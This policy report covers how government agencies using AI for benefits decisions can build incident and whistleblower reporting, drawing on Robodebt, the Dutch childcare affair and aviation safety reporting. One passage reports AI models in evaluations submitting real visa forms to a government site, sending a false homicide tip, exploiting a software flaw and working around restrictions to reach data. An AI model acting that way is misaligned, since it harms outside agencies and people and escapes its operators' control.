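A benefit recipient knows things that officers can't see in her file, such as that her rent payment bounced and she borrowed money from her sister. She probably doesn't know that a model flagged her benefit payment, so she won't think to use a public form headed "AI safety concerns". The form should begin with what happened to her, and the agency should find out whether AI was involved.

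A benefits recipient may not look for a reporting form at all. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent to the manufacturer and only 10 per cent to a government agency. People go to whoever is closest, which for a benefits recipient is the call centre or local office, so staff there need to be able to file a report on her behalf. Reports from the public are likely to be useful even if most reports still come from staff. Wei and Heim also describe an emergency room study in which healthcare workers' reports most often identified new incidents, but reports from patients, families and hospital risk managers helped too.

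A report about the model is separate from an appeal against a decision, so the agency might fix the model in March without correcting a wrong debt from January. The form should tell the recipient how to ask for a review of her own case and warn her about any deadline.

Advocates can see patterns across cases that individual clients can't. A welfare rights centre with 15 clients who are paid every four weeks may spot the problem before any officer does. The agency should let the centre describe all 15 cases in one report, without naming the clients at first.

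The EU gives outsiders a right to complain to someone other than the agency. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The complainant need not have suffered any harm, so an advocacy group can use the right too. But the authority only has to take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 doesn't entitle anyone to a payment or a new decision. For a benefits model, the right will have limited use until the rules for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. Article 86 gives people who are significantly affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which may help them judge whether they have grounds to complain.

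### Suppliers and developers

Suppliers often learn of a fault from one customer before their other customers know about it. The benefits agency can write a duty to notify into the contract, but suppliers may avoid reporting if the wording is unclear or the exemptions are too broad. Wei and Heim describe how US car makers, when the rules on handing over documents about safety defects were unclear, denied that defects existed or that the problems were related to safety. One of them later issued a recall for the same issue. Similarly, when state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, companies didn't report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key.

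A clause requiring notice of "significant AI incidents" would encourage the same behaviour. The agency should instead list specific events, such as a change of model version, a known error affecting any customer, or a complaint of discrimination. The supplier could send a brief first notice within a day and the details later. The supplier's own staff also need access to the agency's reporting channel, so that an engineer with a concern doesn't have to rely on her sales director to pass it on.

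An AI developer can also affect an agency it has no contract with. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed one application for a non-immigrant visa in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised or hacked its systems.

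The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also describes models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. The 20 incomplete forms do seem to have done little harm. The delay is more worrying, since almost five months passed between the first application and the call to the department. Philadelphia's police had a similar complaint about a false homicide tip, which a model sent in July and Anthropic detected in late September.

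An ordinary security desk could easily have missed the applications, because the model used a public form and didn't break into anything. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident an AI system is the source. Hoefer argues that the visa applications look a lot like a control incident.

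The White House task force on advanced AI responded on 9 October that developers must disclose incidents immediately and that the process was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues found that the statement left penalties and enforcement unclear. The task force later put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for developers to report to federal officials. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary and include notifying government, coordinating with affected parties, and setting up channels for outsiders to report incidents to the developer. An agency that notices a burst of odd applications should therefore have someone to contact at the company.

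NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for advanced AI.) Agencies can publish a contact for developers before this is settled. US federal agencies already have to publish a security contact for people who find flaws in their websites. That contact could also take reports about a stray AI agent, if whoever answers knows who runs the affected service, such as a visa form.

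### How far Australian agencies have got

The published transparency statements only partly describe agencies' reporting routes, because they must include a public contact but needn't cover staff channels. The Department of Health and Aged Care has one of the clearer public routes, since its statement invites reports of AI safety concerns. Two other agencies have published the same invitation. The invitation satisfies the requirement for a contact, but readers can't tell who will assess a report or when they will hear back. The department also said it was developing internal AI policies that would apply to contractors and consultants as well as employees.

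In January 2026 the Department of Social Services offered an AI mailbox for "questions or feedback" but didn't mention safety concerns. It had planned to meet the requirement that includes reporting pathways by 1 December, two weeks before the government's deadline. The department has less at stake than the invented benefits agency, because it said it did not use AI for decision-making or in activities that would significantly affect individuals.

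These statements show that some departments have opened a mailbox for the public. They contain almost no evidence about whether an officer in either department would know where to send a concern. An agency could easily test this by asking 50 staff where they would report an unfair model and counting the different answers.

### Comparing the routes on seven dimensions

Wei and Heim drew on nine safety-critical US industries, from nuclear power to healthcare, to identify seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. They had national systems in mind, but the choices apply within an agency too. The benefits agency might make them like this for four of its routes:

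| Dimension | Staff front door | Professional disagreement | Public form | Supplier and developer notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning | Learning, with appeals handled separately | Accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Staff and contractors, to the risk unit | Staff and contractors, to a panel | Recipients and advocates, to the risk unit | Companies, to the risk unit and system owner |
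| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Any disputed technical, legal or policy judgement | Mostly rights and financial harm | Mostly faults, breaches and stray agents |
| How far the risk has gone | Anything from a worry to actual harm | A worry is enough | Usually actual harm | Known faults, near misses and harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary, except for serious incidents | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory for suppliers under the contract |
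| Anonymity | Confidential, with an anonymous option | Name known to the panel | Confidential, with an anonymous option | Company named |
| What follows | Investigation, repair and shared lessons | Written decision and appeal | Reply and a check for similar cases | Repair, audit or contract penalties |

The first row constrains most of the others. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. People who expect a fine won't volunteer their mistakes, while a supplier that faces no consequences may not bother to report. That is a good reason to use different rules for the officer and the supplier, even if both reports go into the same register.

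Whether to allow anonymous reports is harder to decide. An anonymous recipient can warn the agency about a pattern, but the agency can't release her payment without knowing who she is. An anonymous officer can supply case numbers, which may be all an investigator needs. The analyst who disputes the threshold would find it hard to argue her case before a panel without giving her name.

The staff reporting channel will still receive some reports that call for discipline, such as one about a colleague who sold recipients' data. The risk unit should pass these to the integrity unit under rules that staff can read before they report. Otherwise, an officer who admits that she confirmed three bad flags won't know which unit will call her.

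## Why staff warnings fail, and what protects those who give them

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair both harmed people who relied on state payments. In both cases, staff had warned the agency in writing years before it changed course. Neither scandal was about modern AI, but later inquiries published many of the emails and memos, so readers can trace a warning from the person who wrote it to the people who did not act on it.

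### Robodebt: a warning from the front line

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (now Services Australia) used an automated process to find people who had under-reported their wages while on benefits. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly declared no income for the other half. If the tax record covered the whole year, averaging gave her $500 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. The department raised a debt unless she could disprove that figure, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, even though the law required it to assess her actual income for each fortnight.

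In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and to the department's Compliance Help Desk that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Her warnings had no effect. In January 2017 the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, told all staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor knew this was wrong and replied directly to Campbell in February, explaining that she had only ever raised concerns in-house and believed the secretary was being misled. The Canberra Times reported that senior officials then met Taylor and assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change, and the robodebt scheme ran for another two years.

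Taylor had taken her concerns to a manager, a help desk and the head of the department. All three were part of the organisation that had to deliver the scheme's savings, and none had the job of judging whether she was right.

Another long-serving Centrelink worker went to a journalist in January 2017 with a list of errors that were producing false debts. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection from the inquiry's report by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, the minister dictated a response in less than 15 minutes and did not address the errors. The department publicly called the worker's claims incorrect, but it also introduced a manual check, which the inquiry took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

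### Robodebt: the legal advice

Other warnings came from policy officials, lawyers and executives. They had far more authority than Taylor and got little further.

| When | Who raised the problem | With whom | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Policy and legal staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation | Their own superiors | The department was slow to pass the advice to Human Services | Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* |
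| January 2015 | Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager at Social Services | Human Services | The final proposal left out averaging, and a cabinet committee approved it in March | Macdonald |
| January 2017 | Karen Harfield, who ran the programme | Her deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly | By Harfield's account, Golightly angrily rejected her suggestion of declaring a major incident | National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) |
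| January 2017 | Barry Jackson, the acting secretary of Human Services | Golightly, then the department's lawyers | Lawyers began work on an opinion, but the returning secretary and chief counsel took it no further | Mulgan |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a barrister, in a conference paper | An audience that included a Human Services lawyer | The lawyer sent the secretary a summary | Macdonald |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | Services Australia | The scheme ended in November | Macdonald |

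Jackson noticed that the department defended averaging by saying it had always worked that way, so he asked what authority there was for it. Two days later he received an answer about policy and a promise of legal advice. The chief counsel, Annette Musolino, returned from leave and on 23 January asked her branches for every opinion relevant to the disputed scheme. She received 13 replies that day. She later recalled arranging for a colleague to analyse them, but he remembered no such arrangement. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Even on the most charitable reading, nobody clearly had the task of reading the replies together.

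The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which was outside both departments, opened an investigation that same month. The investigation should have exposed the 2014 advice, but the Ombudsman depended on the departments for documents and explanations. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the office, although she had raised concerns about averaging by email two years earlier. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the legislation, and officials cited this as proof that the scheme was lawful. An independent route can therefore make things worse if the agency under investigation controls what the investigator sees.

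Social Services also commissioned an opinion on averaging from a law firm and left it in draft. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that both agencies finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not. This modest rule would have forced someone to take responsibility for the decision to do nothing.

### What fear did to the warnings

Tenille Collins, who had voiced reservations about the proposal in 2014, told the inquiry that Golightly, who has since died, had threatened her job several times. According to The Canberra Times, Collins also said that in December 2016 she authorised switching off the automatic debts for people who did not respond, and that she had to "own up" to this the following March. If her account is right, she made one of the most useful interventions in the whole affair but was afraid to tell her superior for about three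 months, which kept the department from learning why she thought it necessary.

Fear also affected what officials wrote down. Mulgan, a public administration scholar who studied the hearings, describes a deputy secretary who reportedly screamed at a director not to put the scheme's risks in writing. Officials sensed that their superiors did not want bad news, so they also played down a pilot in which many recipients had not responded. On the inquiry's reading of that pilot, about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would have produced debts that were probably inaccurate.

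Accountability came much later, when the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times (*Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce*, 2024). Several of those under investigation described workplaces hostile to critical analysis, where colleagues treated criticism as delay. The Commission attributed 12 of the breaches to Campbell, whose failings included not ensuring that the department sought legal advice in 2017 and not responding sufficiently to some whistleblowers. The anti-corruption inquiry cleared her of corrupt conduct.

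### The Dutch memo

The Dutch tax administration also pays childcare benefits. Over several years it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their payments and demanded repayment, often of tens of thousands of euros. One group of parents had used the same childminding agency, which the administration investigated under the name CAF 11 Hawaii.

Sandra Palmen was a senior legal specialist in the benefits office. In December 2016 her manager asked her to review the office's handling of the CAF 11 file. The country's highest administrative court ruled against the office in March 2017, and within days Palmen had written a memo. She concluded that the office had acted reprehensibly and advised it to change course and compensate the parents.

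Some members of the office's management team discussed the memo, dated 13 March 2017, according to the Belastingdienst, the tax administration. A working group looked into compensation. But the office did not follow the advice, as the chair of a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, later recalled. The parents waited until a committee of outside experts recommended compensation in late 2019. Parliament received part of the memo on 20 October 2020 and the full text on 4 December, according to *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), a letter from the state secretary responsible for benefits. The parliamentary inquiry into the affair never received the memo from the ministry. The government resigned in January 2021.

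The consulting firm PwC then interviewed 38 current and former officials and ministers to find out where the memo had gone. PwC also received internal messages about the memo. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Antwoorden op vragen van het lid Leijten* (2021), an MP described these messages as advice, written in capital letters, not to archive it.

Palmen's position was quite different from Taylor's. She had legal expertise, her manager had asked for her view, a court had just agreed with her, and the right managers read what she wrote. But none of them had to accept her advice or explain in writing why not, and the office could keep her memo from anyone who might have asked for it. Putting a sympathetic person in charge evidently doesn't guarantee that warnings get through either. In 2024 Palmen became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents. De Kruif's *Memo over niet-verstrekken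 toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet* reports that in September 2025 officials wrote an internal memo warning that parents were not receiving all the relevant documents in their cases, and that her ministry said it never reached her.

### What whistleblower laws protect

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing that meets the legal conditions for protection from reprisal. Those conditions vary by country, but most countries protect someone who is mistaken, as long as she had reasonable grounds for her belief.

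| | EU | Australia (federal) | UK | US (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Whistleblower Directive, 2019 | Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 | Employment Rights Act 1996 | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, as amended |
| What the report must concern | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Illegal conduct, maladministration, danger to health or safety, and similar conduct | Crime, breach of a legal obligation, danger to health or safety, and similar failures | Breach of a law or rule, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or substantial and specific danger |
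| Deadline for the agency | Acknowledge in seven days, give feedback within three months | Usually finish investigating within 90 days | None in general | None in general for reports to a manager |
| Disagreement with a policy | Outside, unless it reveals a breach | Expressly outside | Outside, unless it reveals a listed failure | Outside, unless it reveals listed wrongdoing |

The Directive has the most detailed rules on channels. Public bodies must set up an internal channel, keep the reporter's identity confidential and name an impartial person or department to follow up. National governments may exempt public bodies with fewer than 50 workers and municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants. A worker can also report directly to an outside authority. If her employer demotes her after she reports and she challenges this in court, the employer must prove that it had other grounds. The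 body handling her report must tell her within three months what action it has taken or plans to take, and why. It can meet this deadline by writing that it has closed the matter and giving its reasons. Palmen's managers would at least have had to give her theirs.

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the Directive to infringements of the Act. This is of limited help for now, because a worker can only report a breach of a duty that already exists. The duties for high-risk uses, which probably include the benefits model, start in December 2027. Until then, an officer in an EU country would do better to base her report on data protection law, which the Directive already covers.

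Australia's Act is wider than many staff probably realise. It covers contractors' employees as well as officials, and its definition of maladministration includes conduct that is "unreasonable, unjust or oppressive". A report to a supervisor can count as a disclosure even if the officer has never heard of the Act, and the supervisor must then pass it on. So an email to a team leader about unfair flags may be protected. But the Act usually protects a report to an outsider, such as a journalist, only after the internal process has failed or exceeded its time limit.

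Parliament strengthened the Act's protection against reprisals in 2023, and the government then consulted on a second round of changes, including whether to create a body to support whistleblowers. In July 2026 the Human Rights Law Centre was still calling for stronger protection, including for people who give evidence to royal commissions. It is helping Jeannie-Marie Blake, another Robodebt compliance officer, who is suing the Commonwealth. In *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment* (Neilson, 2026), Blake alleges that when she objected to averaging in 2016, her team leader told her she could carry on, ask for a transfer or leave the public service. She also alleges that managers checked more of her work after she gave evidence. The Commonwealth denies ever receiving her concerns about the scheme's lawfulness. The court has yet to decide the case, but a dated receipt from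 2016 would at least have settled whether the Commonwealth received those concerns.

The British law does not require most employers to have a reporting channel. It lets a worker bring a claim to an employment tribunal after her employer has punished her, by which time she may have lost her job. Civil servants can also raise a concern under the Civil Service Code and take it to the independent Civil Service Commission if their department's answer doesn't satisfy them.

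American federal employees can report reprisals to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, and a separate law covers contractors' staff. The statute protecting federal employees excludes some policy-making positions. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify career staff who influence policy and move them into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, where they could fall under that exclusion. The order told agencies to write their own rules against reprisal for these staff, which may not reassure an employee who fears her agency's leaders.

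### Concerns that are not wrongdoing

These laws deal with misconduct, but much of what staff notice about an AI system isn't misconduct. In the benefits agency, an analyst thinks the model's threshold is too low, an officer finds that the model misreads wages paid every four weeks, and a supervisor catches a faulty data load before payday. As far as anyone knows, no rule was broken in the analyst's or the supervisor's case, and the officer's finding looks like an ordinary software fault.

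The model that flags carers and cleaners more often is harder to classify. If most of those workers are women, the agency may be discriminating unlawfully, and a report could qualify in all four systems. If the pattern depends only on irregular hours, an Australian officer could argue that the result is unjust, while an American one would have to show something like gross mismanagement. Neither officer can tell from her own queue which explanation is right, so in effect she has to classify the problem before she knows whether the law will protect her.

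Robodebt is a good reason not to leave that burden with her. In 2016 a manager could have dismissed Taylor's complaint as a dispute about how to estimate income. More than three years passed before the Solicitor-General's opinion established that the method was unlawful. Many serious legal failures probably look like technical disagreements to the staff who first notice them.

An agency can fill much of this gap with its own policy. It can promise that nobody will suffer for raising an AI safety concern in good faith, whether or not the concern qualifies as a protected disclosure, and treat a breach of that promise as misconduct. Whoever receives a report should also check whether it qualifies for legal protection and tell the reporter, because a court may not enforce a policy as it would a statute.

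### Do public servants speak up?

The large surveys are fairly old and cover wrongdoing, not AI. A. J. Brown and colleagues surveyed 7,663 Australian public servants in 118 agencies for a study published in 2008. Of those who had reported wrongdoing in the public interest, 97 per cent went first to someone inside their own organisation. About 22 per cent said managers or colleagues had treated them badly as a result.

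The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed about 42,000 of them in 2010. Around 11 per cent had recently seen or had evidence of wrongdoing. Among those who reported it and believed that others had identified them as the source, roughly a third said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisals. These figures depend on what respondents perceived, and a poor performance rating after a report may have had another cause. The reprisal figure also leaves out people who were too afraid to report.

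The Board's respondents gave more weight to whether the agency would act on a report than to whether it would punish them. This fits Taylor's case. She was willing to write to the head of her department, and she left when she concluded that writing had made no difference. Protection from reprisal is necessary, but an agency that offers nothing else will probably still lose people like her.

If nearly everyone reports internally first, the agency usually gets the first chance to fix a problem, but a bad line manager can also do a lot of damage. Frontline staff in Robodebt went to team leaders and help desks long before any of them spoke to a journalist. The inquiry recommended that Services Australia give staff better ways to provide feedback and have managers respond to it.

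### How aviation gets pilots to report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

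The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could take away their licences, so the FAA brought in NASA to run it. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic describes an event on a form with a detachable strip for her name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and can phone her with questions. They then remove anything that identifies her and return the strip with a date stamp, keeping no copy. They alert whoever can deal with an urgent hazard. De-identified reports go into a public database. The guarantees don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities.

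The stamped strip has a practical use. If the FAA later finds out about the event some other way and decides that the pilot broke a rule, it will waive the fine or suspension if she meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years
- she sent her report within 10 days of the event, or of learning that she might have broken a rule

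The FAA waives the penalty only for people who made an honest mistake and reported it quickly, and even then it can record the violation.

An independent host is the hardest part for a single agency to copy. The benefits agency cannot act as its own independent host, and its 400 officers would not produce enough reports to justify a separate institution. Several agencies could share a host, such as an ombudsman's office or an integrity body. A single department can also use an outside host, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs did in 2000 when it agreed with NASA to set up a confidential patient safety system alongside its own internal reporting. For most agencies, a realistic minimum is that only the risk or integrity unit running the channel holds reporters' names, and that this unit can take a report to the audit committee if the model's owner does nothing.

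NASA removes identifying details from reports, which works because an analyst can warn every airline about a confusing chart without knowing which flight misread it. The practice is poorly suited to a benefits agency, which cannot repay a cleaner without knowing who she is. The agency should therefore keep both the case numbers and the reporter's name, but store them separately and tightly limit who can see the name.

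Limited immunity transfers fairly well from aviation to public agencies, because an agency controls its own discipline. The officer who confirmed three bad flags before noticing the pattern could report them within, say, 10 working days and face no penalty. But the incentive to report would be weaker than in aviation. A pilot whose licence is at stake gains definite protection from the strip, whereas the officer may worry more about her next performance rating or about annoying her team leader. Immunity rules do little to prevent that kind of reprisal, so the agency would also need to check how people have been treated six months or a year after they reported.

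### Objections to anonymity and immunity

An anonymous report about an AI system usually contains claims that anyone with access can check, such as a list of affected cases, so the reporter's motives hardly matter. Managers often object that anonymous channels invite malicious reports, and some reports will be malicious. This objection is stronger for accusations against a named colleague, so the agency should require supporting evidence before acting on those.

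Anonymity can hurt the reporter. The agency can't protect someone from reprisal if it doesn't know who she is, and she may struggle to prove later that she gave the warning. A dated receipt with a private code solves much of this problem, since she can use it to show that the report was hers. Confidential reporting, in which one trusted unit knows her name, is still the better default. Anonymity is for staff who don't trust that unit, so a sudden rise in anonymous reports would suggest that staff are losing trust in it.

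People who have lost money may object on principle to immunity for an officer who held a payment that someone needed for rent. Part of the answer is that the recipient's claim to her money, an apology and a correction does not depend on whether the officer is punished, and she is more likely to get them if the officer admits the mistake. The agency would have to say this plainly, and never use an officer's immunity as a reason to withhold the facts from the person affected.

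Staff may also confirm flags carelessly because they expect a quick form to excuse them. The FAA's conditions address most of this risk, since deliberate violations don't qualify for protection and a recent violation removes it. An agency could likewise withdraw immunity from an officer who keeps reporting the same avoidable mistake, but it should first check whether the model or her workload is causing it.

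Robodebt suggests a further limit on immunity for honest mistakes, which should never cover hiding a warning, misleading an investigator or punishing the person who spoke up. Those were among the scheme's worst failures, and most of the people responsible were senior. By the time the inquiries finished, only four of the 12 officials found to have breached the code of conduct were still in the public service and could face a sanction.

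## What happens after a report

The officer's report about four-weekly wages reaches the risk unit on Monday 2 November 2026. The model next checks payments on Wednesday night, so the unit has three days before the agency may start holding more people's money.

### The first three days

The risk unit can limit the harm before anyone knows the cause. It asks the payments branch to tell all 400 officers how to check a flag by hand when someone is paid every four weeks. The officer adds up the wages the person declared over two fortnights and releases the payment if the total matches the payroll figure. The unit also asks for a list of payments already on hold for the same reason, because those people need their money now. Officers working in a hurry may release a few payments that are too high, and the agency will have to recover the difference, but that is usually a smaller harm than leaving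 someone unable to pay her rent.

Neither step changes the model, so the evidence survives. Someone should still save version 3.2, its settings, the scores and the payroll data as they arrived. If the supplier rushed out version 3.3 on Tuesday, future flags might improve, but the agency could lose its best way to show which past flags were wrong. Article 73 of the AI Act has a similar rule for serious incidents. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of what caused the incident until it has told the authorities.

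To rate severity, triage staff need a rough idea of scale. The officer confirmed 3 of her 26 flags. If all 400 queues look like hers, there have been 10,400 such flags and 1,200 late payments. Colleagues who haven't noticed the pattern may have confirmed half of theirs, which would make 5,200. A database query should replace these guesses within a day or two. Until then, triage staff should use the higher figure, because downgrading a report costs little. The agency might use levels like these:

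| Severity | Typical report | Who hears about it | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | People are losing income now, possibly in their thousands | Head of the agency and governance body | Within four hours |
| High | People have lost income but the fault seems confined, or many people have each lost a little | Accountable official and system owner | Within one working day |
| Moderate | A near miss, or a pattern that looks unfair with no known loss so far | System owner | Within five working days |
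| Low | A single error that someone has already corrected | Risk unit | Monthly review |

The four-weekly report is initially rated critical. By Monday afternoon it also needs an owner, one named person who is responsible for it until the agency has corrected the last payment. Without one, it could be unclear who should handle the report, just as nobody in Robodebt was clearly responsible for reading the 13 legal opinions together. The report's owner should not also be the model's owner.

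### Who can switch the model off

If an agency switches off a model that checks payments, every payment goes out unchecked. Recipients lose nothing, and the agency bears the cost of any overpayments the model would have caught. The choice is harder with a model that moves the most urgent disability claims to the front of the queue, because suspending it would make those people wait longer. An agency should therefore write down in advance how staff would work without each system, and occasionally test that plan.

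It can also suspend part of a system. The benefits agency could stop sending officers flags on people paid every four weeks and leave the rest running, or return to an earlier version if that one didn't have the fault.

In its guidance on impact assessments, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests recording who can start and stop a system in normal operation, and who can stop it when immediate action is needed to prevent harm. It advises agencies to spread these roles among several officers where feasible and to choose people with enough skill and seniority, but it doesn't specify which officers.

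The executive who sponsored the system should be able to suspend it at any time, since she knows what a suspension would disrupt. But she shouldn't be the only person who can. She argued for the model and is accountable for its savings, so suspending it may mean missing her target and admitting a mistake. The evidence is always incomplete in the first week after a report, which gives her a respectable reason to wait for more.

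A workable rule would let either the sponsor or the head of the risk unit suspend the model for up to ten working days, with written reasons. The governance body would then decide whether to extend the suspension, and nobody could restart the model without its agreement. Risk staff may suspend systems too readily, since they have no savings target. The time limit restricts the disruption this can cause, and the governance body can review each year how many suspensions were justified.

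### Correcting earlier decisions

The manual check protects people from Wednesday onwards but doesn't help anyone who has already lost a payment. The agency has to search for these people because few will know to appeal.

Suppose the search finds 2,900 people who are paid wages every four weeks and whose payments the agency wrongly held. About 650 are still waiting, and the agency can pay them at once. Another 2,100 got their money late and may have paid bank fees or borrowed at high interest. The remaining 150 now have a debt on their record. The agency must cancel it and refund anything they have repaid. Federal agencies in Australia can also pay discretionary compensation for losses caused by defective administration, and this could cover a bank fee.

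A search of held payments will miss some people. If a recipient never sent the documents, the agency may have cancelled her benefit, and her file will show a failure to respond instead of a bad flag. The model also uses past corrections to calculate its scores. Unless the agency removes the false corrections, the first flag may make these 2,900 people more likely to be flagged again next year.

Each affected person should get a letter explaining what went wrong, what part the model played, what the agency has changed on their file and how to challenge the result. The agency also needs to count the letters that come back unopened, because people who missed rent payments may have moved.

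### Finding the cause and closing the report

The officer thinks the model mishandles a month's wages when they are paid in one fortnight. An investigator can test this with the saved copy. She takes 200 of the flagged cases, spreads each wage evenly over two fortnights, changes nothing else and runs the model again. If most of the scores fall below the flagging threshold, the officer was right. If the scores barely change, the investigator has to look for another cause, such as the payroll feed or a recent update.

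She also needs to find out why nobody caught the fault earlier. The test cases may have included hardly anyone with four-weekly wages. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that tests on limited or skewed data can miss a system's shortcomings, and in that case better testing before launch would have exposed the fault. Or the model may have worked well until August, when a large supermarket chain changed how often it paid its staff. The agency calls this data drift, a change in the input data from the data used to train the model, and only monitoring after launch could have caught it.

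The investigator should not come from the team that built or bought the model. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The brief is about companies that develop the most advanced AI, but the reasoning also applies to an agency, which could use internal audit or borrow someone from another department.

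The officer who sent the report should get a receipt the same day, a note once the hand-check is in place, and an explanation at the end. If the agency decides to do nothing, she needs the reasons and the name of someone else she can go to. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 773 doctors and nurses in South Australian hospitals for a study published in 2006. The most common barrier to reporting in both groups was lack of feedback, which about 58 per cent of the doctors and 62 per cent of the nurses said put them off.

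The last step is to record the lesson so that it remains in use after the people involved have left. The agency would do better to add a few hundred cases with four-weekly wages to the tests that every new version must pass than to issue a reminder to be careful, which would depend on 400 officers remembering it. It would also do well to have someone check in February that the flags have stopped. GovAI likewise recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, with follow-up to make sure they do.

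### Using the IT incident process

Australia's policy requires agencies to align AI incidents with IT incident management, which gives them response deadlines, a procedure for major incidents, and the IT desk's on-call staff. An agency that built a separate AI process would probably spend its first year with a mailbox that no one answered at night.

However, IT incident management aims to restore normal service as quickly as possible. Staff usually set a ticket's priority by how urgent the fault is and how much of the service it disrupts, and close the ticket when the service works again. Even if the IT team accepted the four-weekly report and installed a fix, it could close the ticket with 2,900 people still out of pocket. The team might also overwrite the evidence, since restarting a system or restoring an old version is often the quickest repair.

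Procedures for restoring a system are even less suited to the model that flags carers and cleaners more often, because it is already working as specified. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to consider the need to disengage a system in their business continuity, data breach and security response plans, but those plans would not normally cover unfair treatment.

An agency can keep the IT process and change a few of its rules:

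- The ticket asks whether the system could be treating people wrongly even if it is working as designed. A "yes" or "don't know" sends a copy to someone who understands benefits law and can compare outcomes between groups.
- Staff set the priority by the effect on recipients as well as on the service.
- Nobody restarts or updates the system until someone has saved the evidence.
- The ticket stays open until the report's owner confirms that the agency has corrected earlier decisions.

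The agency can also have software open a ticket automatically when it detects unfairness. Monitoring software already alerts the IT desk when a server stops responding. If the agency has set a fairness threshold, such as carers' payments waiting no more than a day longer on average than other people's, the same software can raise an alert when the gap exceeds it. The agency then doesn't have to wait for an officer to notice a pattern that is hard to see from her own queue.

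### What the United States requires for high-impact AI

US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which the White House budget director signed in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover high-impact AI. They would probably apply to the payment model, because the memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding whether someone stays eligible for a benefit or for detecting fraud against government services. An agency could argue that the model is not high-impact because a flag only leads an officer to open a file, but it would have to make that case in writing to its chief AI officer, who oversees its use of AI, and publish a summary. Human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-impact category.

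Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, with comments from an independent reviewer
- monitoring for harm and poor performance
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- a way for end users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate

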